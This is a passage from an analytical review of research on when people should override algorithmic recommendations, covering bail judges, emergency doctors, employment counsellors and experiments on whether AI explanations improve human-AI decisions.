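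Unlike Goldberg, who knew every patient's diagnosis, courts don't know what jailed defendants would have done. Judges also differ in how many people they are willing to release. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) dealt with both problems in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city that covered 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020.

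The city's algorithm was a simple point system. It gave each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest, and it recommended jail only for those with the highest score for a new arrest. Judges deviated from 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. They released 83% of defendants, including those who paid money bail.

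A strict judge will usually see less misconduct among the people she releases than a lenient judge, even if she is no better at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 80% with the lowest scores:

difference = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released at the same rate

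Misconduct means missing court or getting arrested again. A judge who deviated only because she was stricter or more lenient would have a difference of zero, since she would still rank defendants as the algorithm does. A positive difference means she ranked them less accurately than the algorithm did.

The second rate is partly unknown because some of the defendants the algorithm would have released were in jail. The researchers estimated the missing part by comparing strict and lenient judges. This comparison was possible because judges worked in rotation, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges nearly at random.

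To estimate the missing rate, the researchers took all defendants at or below a given score and plotted, for each of the 62 judges, the share the judge released against the share of those released who later committed misconduct. They fitted a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where its height estimates the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released. The estimate was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing. They repeated this for other scores and joined the results, which gave them a misconduct rate for the algorithm at each judge's release rate.

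On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. In the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, they repeat the 90% and 10% figures and still describe most judges' overrides as no better than random.

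The comparison with the algorithm holds up much better than the comparison with chance, as the working paper's alternative calculations show:

| Calculation | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Curved line instead of a straight one | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for the time of the shift | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
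| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |

The 69% depends heavily on the estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. Among those the judges did release, 15.9% committed misconduct. Together, these figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have done so if released. That is surprisingly low, because the algorithm had recommended jail for four in ten of them, and 29% of the released defendants with the same recommendation committed misconduct. The 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were two points higher, the implied rate for jailed defendants would be about 21%, and the judges as a group would be better than chance.

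Luck does not explain all the differences between judges. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two, after correcting for statistical error. But they say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to be reliable, even though the average judge had about 600 cases. So a court would often lack the data to tell a particular judge that her deviations do harm.

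The comparison also assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city makes that their only aim, and the researchers found similar results across kinds of misconduct and groups of defendants. But other pressures can affect when judges deviate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct. A record made up mostly of election-season cases would therefore misrepresent how much a judge trusts the algorithm.

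### Judges compared with models of their own decisions

A judge who does worse than the algorithm may be misreading the file or misusing what isn't in it. To find out, Chen (2018), in *Using Machine Learning to Detect Human Rights Abuses*, proposes comparing the judge with her policy model, which predicts her decisions. If she does better than the model, she is probably responding to something important that the data don't contain. If she does worse, she is probably responding to things that don't matter.

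Angelova and colleagues ran this test on two groups of judges instead of on individuals. They called judges "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the algorithm, and the rest "high-skill", so even a judge with an 80% probability of doing worse would count as high-skill. As a group, though, the high-skill judges had misconduct rates 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill judges' rates were 3.5 points above the algorithm's.

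The researchers trained a policy model for each group on the same features as the algorithm, then applied it at each judge's release rate. The two models produced almost identical misconduct rates, both slightly higher than the algorithm's, so both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way. The high-skill judges did better than their policy model, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The low-skill judges' policy model accounted for only 0.7 points of their 3.5-point gap, or 1.0 when the researchers added other details from the report the judges read. The rest came from these judges' departures from their own usual pattern.

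This repeats Goldberg's result with higher stakes but also shows its limit, because some judges beat the model of themselves. However, the researchers sorted the judges by the same outcomes they then used for the test. Some of the gap between each group and its policy model must therefore be luck, although the correlation of 0.64 suggests much of it is not.

It is also unclear what the better judges knew. Judges in this city generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything from the defendant. The high-skill judges may have read the report's descriptions of charges more carefully. They may also have changed what defendants did, because they were 12.8 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to order supervision before trial and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug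 or alcohol conditions. If supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who often orders it will have better results without being better at predicting who is dangerous.

The court records do contain some systematic misweighting. Among defendants with the same risk score and otherwise similar files, low-skill judges were 9.1 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, compared with 3.3 points for high-skill judges. They were also harder on people without a telephone number, but more willing than high-skill judges to release defendants with a violent charge involving an adult or a warning sign noted by a court officer. Angelova and colleagues say that the violent charges and warning signs predict misconduct and that addresses and telephone numbers predict little about it, but they don't report the results behind these claims.

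The finding about addresses should worry the judge in the running example, who also distrusts out-of-state addresses. It does not quite prove her wrong, because selective labels can hide the risk of the out-of-state defendants whom judges jailed. She could test her habit by looking at judges who release nearly all such defendants. If those defendants return to court about as often as local ones, she has little reason to treat the address as a strong warning.

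Researchers can trace some noise to a cause. Angelova and colleagues studied how judges changed after their first case in which a defendant had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while free before trial. A different judge had usually released that defendant, and the case gave almost no information about the defendants who came next. Yet the judge's release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. It fell by 10.0 points for non-white defendants and 0.7 points for white defendants.

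Most of the extra detentions went against recommendations to release. The misconduct rate among released defendants fell by only 0.1 points, but the standard error was 2.5 points, so the data can't rule out a useful reduction. Low-skill judges accounted for the whole reaction, with a fall of 5.6 points compared with a rise of 0.2 for high-skill judges, though the difference between the groups was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.064). No explanation of a single decision would reveal this pattern, because each file would contain some plausible reason to detain. Only the timing across many cases shows that something else influenced the decisions.

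### Doctors who test too much and too little

Studies of hospitals can avoid some of the difficulties of studying courts, because an illness that a doctor misses often shows itself later. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied decisions about whether to test emergency patients for a blocked artery in the heart. They used all 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital from 2010 to 2015. They trained a model on two-thirds of the data to predict the test's result from information available when the doctor decided, then looked for mistakes in the remaining third.

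They did not assume that the model was right whenever a doctor deviated from it. They used it only to pick out groups of patients, then looked at what happened to them. In their account, a doctor should test a patient when the risk of a blockage exceeds a threshold t, which depends on the costs of testing and the benefits of treatment:

best for the patient and society: test if b > t

what the doctor does: test if h > t − v

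Here b is the true risk, h is the doctor's estimate, and v is positive if the doctor gains something from testing, such as a fee. A fee lowers the doctor's threshold for testing, which can explain why low-risk patients get tests but not why high-risk patients go without them. If both happen at a hospital, some of the doctors' estimates must be wrong.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer found both too much testing and too little. Tests looked worthwhile on average, at $89,714 for each year of life gained, but 62% cost more than $150,000 per year of life. Many patients with a high predicted risk went untested. Over the next thirty days, these patients had serious heart problems at rates above the threshold at which existing medical guidelines call for a test, and a third of those problems ended in death.

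The doctors did have private information. Some patients had an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which the main model didn't use. When the researchers added these recordings, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had one, and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. Counting every deviation from the original model as a mistake would therefore have meant blaming doctors for having information the model lacked. This is why the argument relies so heavily on patients' later heart problems.

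A doctor might also leave a high-risk patient untested because he is too frail for surgery. The researchers think this explains little, since many of these patients didn't get even an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and harmless. They also compared shifts, because some emergency teams test more than others and patients don't choose which team they get. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year, a reduction of 32%. Teams that test more may also be more careful in other ways, which would account for some of the reduction, but this is unlikely to be the main explanation because patients as a whole did no better on those shifts.

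The doctors' pattern of testing suggests where they went wrong. They tested too many patients with chest pain, the symptom most people associate with a heart attack. The model that best predicted whom doctors would test was much simpler than the one that best predicted the test results. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that doctors think about risk too simply. Hoffman's warning applies here too, because noise in doctors' decisions would make it hard for any model to detect the finer distinctions doctors draw.

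### When the data can prove a mistake

Both studies needed assumptions about what the decision-maker was trying to do. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) works out which assumptions are enough to identify a person's prediction mistakes when researchers know neither the person's preferences nor everything the person knew.

An invented example shows how such a proof can work. A judge releases some defendants under 25, and 50% of them miss court. She also jails some defendants over 40 on the same charge, and evidence from more lenient judges shows that at most 30% of them would have missed court. Assume she judges risk accurately and jails anyone whose risk is above a single threshold. That threshold must be at least 50%, or she would not have released all the younger defendants, but it must also be at most 30%, or she would not have jailed all the older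 ones. No threshold meets both conditions, however much private information she had about each person. So if she does apply one threshold to everybody, she must be misjudging how age relates to risk.

The argument fails if the judge's threshold depends on age. She may think that jail harms young people more and so accept a higher risk for them, which would make her decisions consistent. A researcher therefore has to rule out, on legal or other grounds, that a feature such as age affects how much risk the judge will tolerate. The researcher also needs some limit on what jailed defendants would have done if released, which random assignment of defendants to judges can provide.

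Rambachan applied his test to judges in New York City and estimates that at least 20% made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is compatible with Angelova and colleagues' 90%, even ignoring that the studies cover different cities, because his figure is a minimum and includes only judges whose decisions could not be justified by any preferences the test allows. A judge whose decisions are merely noisy can do worse than an algorithm without failing his test.

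### Irrelevant influences and indifference

If a violent case can sway a judge for several shifts, it should matter which of her decisions it sways. Chen argues that irrelevant influences show most where a judge is close to indifferent between the options. He pictures the cost to the judge of departing from the sentence she thinks right as a parabola, which is steep if she cares a great deal and nearly flat if she doesn't. A simple version of the idea is that she chooses the sentence s that minimises:

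k(s − s*)² − ws

In this model, the judge chooses the sentence s = s* + w / 2k, where s* is the sentence she thinks right, k is how much she minds departing from it, and w is the pull of something irrelevant, such as her mood. If she minds half as much, the same mood moves the sentence twice as far. On this view, the size of an irrelevant factor's effect is a rough measure of how little she minds getting the decision wrong.

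*Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* (Chen, 2018) describes several findings that could reflect judges' indifference. American judges who sentence people on the defendant's birthday round down the days in the sentence but leave the months unchanged. Chen's explanation is that judges put days and months in separate mental categories, but indifference would explain it too, since a judge has little reason to care whether a sentence ends a few days earlier. In asylum cases, a win by the local football team the day before raised the chance of a grant by 3.7 percentage points for applicants without a lawyer and by only about 0.5 points for those with one, though the evidence for this difference is weak (p < 0.10).

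Football may matter less when an asylum applicant has a lawyer because the lawyer makes the judge pay more attention to the applicant. It may also matter less because lawyers mostly take strong claims. A good mood can change a yes-or-no decision only when the case is close, so football would affect strong claims less even if the judge cared equally about everyone. The parabola doesn't account for this because it describes sentences of any length, whereas asylum is either granted or denied. We can't determine from the football results whether a judge is torn between balanced reasons or doesn't care which option is right.

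Chen also suggests that a judge whose decisions nobody can predict may be open to irrelevant influences, and that one whose decisions anyone can predict before the hearing may be ignoring the facts. In the asylum data, using information available by the end of the case raised a model's accuracy only from 78% to 82%, so the hearings seem to have added little. A model that always predicted refusal would be right about 65% of the time. Because both high and low predictability can count as signs of indifference, neither is convincing without evidence about what influenced the judge.

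What repeated deviations reveal also depends on the standard used to judge them. Chen describes prosecutors' screeners in New Orleans, who decide which arrests to pursue. The strictest screeners, who let the fewest people go, should have let go only the safest. Instead, their choices looked almost unrelated to the predicted risk of reoffending. Chen takes this as possible indifference, but a screener may drop a case because the evidence is weak. If so, choices that look random with respect to risk could reflect careful judgment of the evidence.

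### People's own reasons

Researchers can ask a judge about an odd pattern in their record. Angelova and colleagues surveyed 28 of the judges they studied, who rated the importance of nineteen factors in deciding whether to impose money bail. High- and low-skill judges gave similar ratings to the facts that the algorithm used, which agrees with the court records. High-skill judges were 16.4 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to give above-median importance to personal circumstances such as mental health, drug use and money, and 19.0 points less likely to give it to race and gender.

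The answers match the judges' conduct only in part. High-skill judges imposed money bail less often and ordered treatment more often, as one would expect of people who think about defendants' finances and health. The researchers say that the answers about race also match the court records, but in those records the groups differed only slightly in how race affected release, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). A survey of 28 judges can do little more than suggest what the better ones attend to. It also couldn't have revealed the reaction to violent cases, because a recent case in another file was not among the nineteen factors.

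Judges might not have reported that reaction even if someone had asked. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. All four were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by drawing on common beliefs about which reasons are sensible, so an outsider could have guessed the same answer. A shopper might mention the quality of the knit, just as a judge might mention a missing telephone number.

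Their argument is about what influenced a decision, and it doesn't imply that people are wrong about the facts they cite. A clerk can check the case details in the Texas magistrates' written reasons. The short labels available to judges in Albright's Kentucky study are less useful, since "flight risk" mostly restates the decision to jail someone.

A court could check recorded reasons against outcomes, just as it checks deviations. Suppose a judge often releases high-risk defendants and writes that she did so because a relative promised to bring them to court. If these defendants miss fewer court dates than the outcome model predicts, the promise is useful private information, and the court could add it to the file. If they miss as many as predicted, the judge was wrong to rely on the promise, even though she gave her reason sincerely.

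## Do people decide better when a recommendation is explained?

A court that understands why its judges deviate from a model's predictions still has to decide what to show them. Suppose it already shows them the model's recommendation and is considering adding an explanation. To find out whether the explanation helps, the court should compare judges who see both with judges who see only the recommendation. If it instead used judges who get no help as the comparison group, it would mistake the recommendation's own effect for an effect of the explanation.

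The court should also measure separately how often people follow correct recommendations and how often they put wrong ones right. For decisions with a known right answer:

accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × c

Here q is the model's accuracy, a is the share of its correct recommendations that people follow, and c is the share of its wrong ones that they replace with the right answer.

The doctor in the earlier example, whose model was right in 80% of cases, followed 85% of its correct answers and rejected 30% of its wrong ones, so her accuracy was 74%. Suppose an explanation makes her trust the model more, so that she follows 95% of its correct answers but rejects only 10% of its wrong ones. Her accuracy rises to 78%, although she catches far fewer of the model's mistakes. If the model were right only half the time, the same change would lower her accuracy from 57.5% to 52.5%.

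*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes one set of studies in which people did better with explained recommendations than with unexplained ones. But it is unclear whether the explanations improved people's judgment or convinced them to trust the AI blindly. In many other studies, explanations made people worse at knowing when to rely on the AI.

### Pooled results from many experiments

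Max Schemmer and colleagues combined the results of many studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022). People who received explained recommendations performed better than people without help. But they did not perform detectably better than people who saw the AI's predictions without explanations.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

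On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people (g = −0.54), but it did better than both when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. When it was to identify birds in photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, deviations are most useful when they come from people who do the task best without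 the AI.

Explanations made no significant difference:

| | With an explanation | Without an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of results | 142 | 228 |
| g compared with people alone | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| g compared with the better of people and AI | −0.25 | −0.21 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. However, this table mostly compares different experiments, so if researchers tend to add explanations to harder tasks, a real benefit could fail to show up in the averages. Two averages can also be nearly equal because explanations help in some experiments and do harm in others.

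A later meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to search for, read and analyse experiments with generative AI, such as large language models. Its October 2026 data cover 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Unlike in the earlier meta-analysis, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

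That association doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger gain, because the AIs that gave explanations may also have been more accurate or been used on easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such associations without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the analysis exploratory. They report the association only for the gain over people alone, not for the comparison with the better of people and AI. Their checks of the agents' work covered just 30 papers at each step. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the analysis offers little evidence about the risk scores that courts use.

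### Explanations that reveal a bias

Some hope that explanations will alert people to a biased model. Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision Making* (2024). According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary of the experiment, an AI predicted from 134,436 short biographies whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants then read biographies and decided whether to override the AI's recommendations.

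Some explanations highlighted words in the biographies that were relevant to the task, such as "research" or "schools", while others highlighted words related to gender, such as "he" or "she". Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw the gender words, because they suspected bias. But these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

One would expect this if the highlighted words revealed something about the model but not about the person in the biography. A model that relies on "she" to predict "teacher" may be unfair and still predict this woman's job correctly. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases, and people reject an extra 4.5% of both its correct and its wrong answers. In 100 yes-or-no cases, they would replace 3.6 correct answers with wrong ones and correct 0.9 wrong answers.

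The experiment compared two kinds of explanation, so the 4.5 points don't measure the effect of having an explanation instead of none. Participants may also have reasons other than accuracy to override a biased model, such as refusing on principle to let "she" count towards the answer. According to Gallaga, however, De-Arteaga says the explanations did not make decisions fairer either.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 457 American clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some saw only an AI's predictions, and others also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced those predictions.

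For some cases, the researchers used models that they had deliberately biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The AI changed their accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

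A heat map can reveal a bias, for example by highlighting bones when the question is about the lungs. But when the models were biased, clinicians who saw heat maps lost most of the accuracy that clinicians without them lost. The heat maps improved accuracy with biased models by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A useful benefit therefore remains possible, but in this study the heat maps were not a reliable safeguard.

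The participants who read biographies could easily see that "she" was a poor reason. Clinicians have to know what a normal heat map looks like to recognize a suspicious one, and most have little practice at that. Even if they do notice the problem, they still have to work out the right diagnosis without the model.

### Counsellors and stock planners

People at work know more about their task than most participants in online experiments, and they have stronger opinions. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) studied counsellors at a public employment agency in a European country from October 2019 to June 2020. The counsellors judged whether newly registered people had a low, medium or high risk of staying unemployed for a year or more. They saw an algorithm's assessment, kept or overrode it, and rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to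 5.

The researchers randomly chose three of six job centres to show explanations alongside the algorithm's assessments. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the assessment, according to SHAP.

Wan and colleagues estimated what the counsellors already believed by fitting what amounts to a policy model to the counsellors' final assessments. Seven features had the most influence, including age and a social integration subsidy. They then counted how many of these seven appeared among the six features in each explanation. For centres without explanations, they used the features that SHAP would have listed.

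A match raised counsellors' confidence more when they could see it. The difference in confidence between cases with at least four matches and cases with none was 0.28 points larger at the centres that showed explanations. This effect shrank to 0.08 points when the comparison group included cases with one match, and to 0.03 when it also included cases with two.

The explanations also affected how confident counsellors were in their deviations. Counsellors tended to raise the algorithm's risk level for people with certain features, such as being from outside the European Union or having only nine years of schooling. When a counsellor raised the level and the explanation contained at least two of these features, seeing the explanation had an effect of 0.27 points on confidence, relative to cases with no such features. For deviations that lowered the risk level, the effect was 0.10 points.

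An explanation of an algorithm's assessment can make a person more confident about overriding it. For example, if the algorithm counts foreign nationality towards a medium risk, a counsellor who already doubts foreign applicants' prospects may read this as support for choosing "high", and so count nationality twice.

These results are less certain than their low p-values make them seem. Wan and colleagues randomised six job centres, and there are only 20 ways to choose three of them, so a test that reshuffled whole centres could never give a one-sided p-value below 0.05. They instead reshuffled individual assessments, which treats counsellors in the same centre as unrelated. They argue that differences between centres would not easily explain why the effect grew with the number of matches.

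Another weakness of their policy model is that the counsellors made their assessments after seeing the algorithm's, so some of the beliefs the researchers attribute to them may have come from the algorithm. Because the study reports confidence but not who stayed unemployed, it can't show whether the explanations made the assessments better or worse.

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) did measure performance in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-Making Performance*. They ran an experiment with a large fashion company whose employees decided how many units of each product to send to each store. They compared an interpretable algorithm with one that performed about equally well but that employees could not follow.

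When employees felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted the opaque algorithm's recommendations more often than the interpretable one's and made better decisions with them. The researchers observed and interviewed employees to find out why. Employees who could follow the interpretable algorithm thought they could see where it went wrong, and their corrections often made its recommendations worse. When they used the opaque algorithm, knowing that colleagues had helped develop and test it reassured them.

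The experiment compared two algorithms, so it doesn't show what would happen if the company added an explanation to the opaque one. It also complicates the advice to prefer interpretable models. A stock planner who can see every step of a calculation can correct a real error, but she can also change a step that was right. Whether she does more good than harm depends on how much relevant information she has that the algorithm lacks.

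### Tasks where explanations helped

An explanation is most likely to help when people have not yet made good use of what is in front of them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make this precise with the ideal decision-maker from the umbrella example. If R is again her average payoff, then:

R(file, prediction and explanation) = R(file and prediction)

A program calculates the explanation from the file and the prediction, so the explanation can't contain anything about the case that isn't already in them. The explanation can improve a person's decisions only because people don't use the file perfectly. The equation assumes the person can see the whole file, but a judge who saw only the prediction, "36%", would learn something from an explanation that mentioned two missed hearings.

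The same reasoning gives an upper limit on how much an explanation could help. Guo and colleagues consider a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless one scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5. Using hospital records that included chest X-rays, they estimate that an ideal doctor who used the whole file would score about 0.12 higher than one who ignored it. This gain is roughly 25% of the score achievable without any information about the patient, which leaves room for explanations to help.

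They also calculated how well an ideal doctor could do with the explanation instead of the file. Examples of similar patients would help more than LIME or SHAP values, but all three would help much less than the file. An explanation can therefore point a doctor to something in the file, but it is a poor replacement for reading the file.

Guo and colleagues apply this approach to earlier experiments. Explanations helped people detect deception but hardly helped them classify sentiment, such as whether a review is positive or negative. They relate the difference to how much new information the explanations added to people's own judgments. Most people can tell that a review is positive without help, but they are much worse at spotting fake reviews, as the 55% accuracy in the hotel experiment suggests. This also fits the house-price experiment, in which ordinary SHAP values had almost no effect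 but highlighting underused information helped.

The largest benefit in these experiments came from explanations of logic questions, even though the text of a logic question contains everything needed to answer it. An ideal reasoner would therefore gain nothing from an AI's answer or its explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten LSAT questions and randomly assigned 20 people to each kind of help. The AI was right on 60% of the questions.

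| Help | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations, written by ChatGPT-5, raised accuracy by 24 percentage points over the answer alone. By the formula at the start, 16 of those points came from following more correct answers (0.6 × 26.7) and 8 from correcting more wrong ones (0.4 × 20). Only the people who saw these explanations did better than the AI by itself. Always following the AI would have given them a score of 60%, so blind trust can't explain their result.

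The experiment was small, however, and people with these explanations still left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected. The paper also reports identical test statistics for differences in accuracy and in error correction, so at least one of the two is probably wrong. The gap in accuracy is large enough that it is unlikely to be only chance, but other researchers should repeat the experiment before a court relies on it.

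Cohen and colleagues got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation, which was either text by a language model or a heat map. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after they saw the explanation.

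Researchers assigned 100 people to solve visual puzzles either without help or with different kinds of AI help. The AI was right on six of ten puzzles. People without help were right 24.6% of the time, and the groups with AI were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time. Adding explanations, heat maps or probabilities to the AI's answer did not significantly improve accuracy.

People who saw a language model's explanation followed 84.2% of the AI's correct answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. People who saw probabilities followed 75.8% of the correct answers and corrected 37.5% of the wrong ones. With 20 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. The groups also saw different AIs, since the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a network built for such puzzles.

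### Persuasive reasons from language models

Longer explanations from a language model seem to convince more people, at least about the political leaning of news articles. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to label American news articles as left, centre or right and rate their confidence. Participants did both again after seeing a label from GPT-4 with either a brief or a detailed explanation.

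The odds that people changed their label were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones. For example, if 10% changed it after a brief explanation, three times the odds would mean 25% after a detailed one. AI help also made people more confident, whether or not GPT-4's label matched the political label of the article's publisher.

It's hard to say whether people changed their labels for the worse. The publisher's label is only a rough standard, because a right-leaning newspaper can publish a neutral article. A detailed explanation may also have helped readers notice loaded words they had missed. Wang and colleagues write that explanations may help people interpret an article, but are also dangerous because they raise confidence without good grounds. They compared different amounts of explanation, rather than an explanation with none.

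Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a trade article from August 2026, describes another experiment, which directly compared recommendations with and without explanations. Researchers affiliated with Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington asked 228 experienced evaluators to screen nearly 50 entries to an MIT innovation challenge. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of four experts.

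Recommendations without a rationale brought the evaluators' decisions closer to the experts', but adding a rationale removed this improvement. Evaluators who read a rationale were more willing to follow a recommendation to reject an entry, so they rejected more entries that the experts wanted to keep and passed fewer that the experts would have rejected. The researchers say that rationales suppress "productive overrides", in which a person checks a persuasive recommendation and rightly overrules it.

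Evaluators who saw the AI's recommendations agreed with it about 75% of the time, with or without rationales, compared with 54% for those who hadn't seen the recommendations. If those with rationales followed more recommendations to reject, they probably followed fewer recommendations to pass. The rationales may therefore have made evaluators stricter without making them more likely to follow the AI overall. The researchers suggest this could be because people give more weight to negative information, and a list of an entry's weaknesses makes rejection easy to justify.

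The article is a secondhand account and doesn't say how much the error rates changed. Even the experts' verdicts are only opinions about early ideas and don't show which ones later succeeded. Still, the experiment raises the question of whether a written case for jailing a defendant affects a judge more than an equally good case for releasing him. Overall accuracy would hide such a difference, so a court should count the two kinds of error separately.

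### Why people follow wrong recommendations

Researchers have proposed several reasons for overreliance. How people respond to right and wrong recommendations can help to tell them apart:

| Effect of the explanation | Correct recommendations that people follow | Wrong recommendations that people reject |
|---|---|---|
| It persuades people regardless of whether the model is right | More | Fewer |
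| It makes people suspicious of the model in general | Fewer | More |
| It helps people check the answer | More | More |

The LSAT results fit the last row, and the overrides in the biography experiment look more like general suspicion. Persuasion best explains results in which confidence rises but accuracy doesn't, as with the visual puzzles. It would also account for why detailed explanations tend to change more people's minds about the news.

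An explanation can persuade people even if nothing in it is true of the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between an explanation's plausibility, or how sensible it seems to people, and its faithfulness, or how closely it reflects the model's calculation. But even a faithful explanation can mislead. If a model relied on a defendant's address, accurately explaining this might convince a judge who already distrusts people who live there to accept its recommendation, even if the model was wrong to use the address.

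The counsellors' experiment provides the best evidence that existing beliefs matter. Wan and colleagues found that counsellors tended to become less confident when an explanation had little in common with what they already considered important. If explanations simply persuaded people, they should have raised confidence every time. Explanations that confirm existing beliefs can support deviating from a recommendation as easily as following it, so they don't only cause overreliance.

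People may also follow a wrong recommendation because checking it isn't worth the effort. In a simple version of this idea, a person checks if:

chance that the AI is wrong × chance of finding the error × value of fixing it > cost of checking

Suppose an AI is wrong in one case out of five, a check finds half of its errors, and each correction is worth £1. A check is then worth 10p on average. Someone who values the time it takes at more than 10p will accept the recommendation without checking, even if she doesn't trust the AI completely.

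Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that many people hardly look at explanations. They asked 283 people to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final decision. Some saw no explanation, while others saw highlights, a bar chart or text showing which features had mattered.

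Some of the explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, as a test of attention, and 87% of the participants who saw this test failed it. People took less than five seconds over their final decision in 44.8% of all cases. Their accuracy still rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, about the same as the AI's 73%.

The test was demanding because the case was easy and the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. If people and the AI make mistakes independently, the accuracy figures imply that the AI is wrong in about 16% of cases where it agrees with the person and about 41% where it disagrees. Checking is therefore much more worthwhile after a disagreement, and participants took nearly twice as long when the AI contradicted them.

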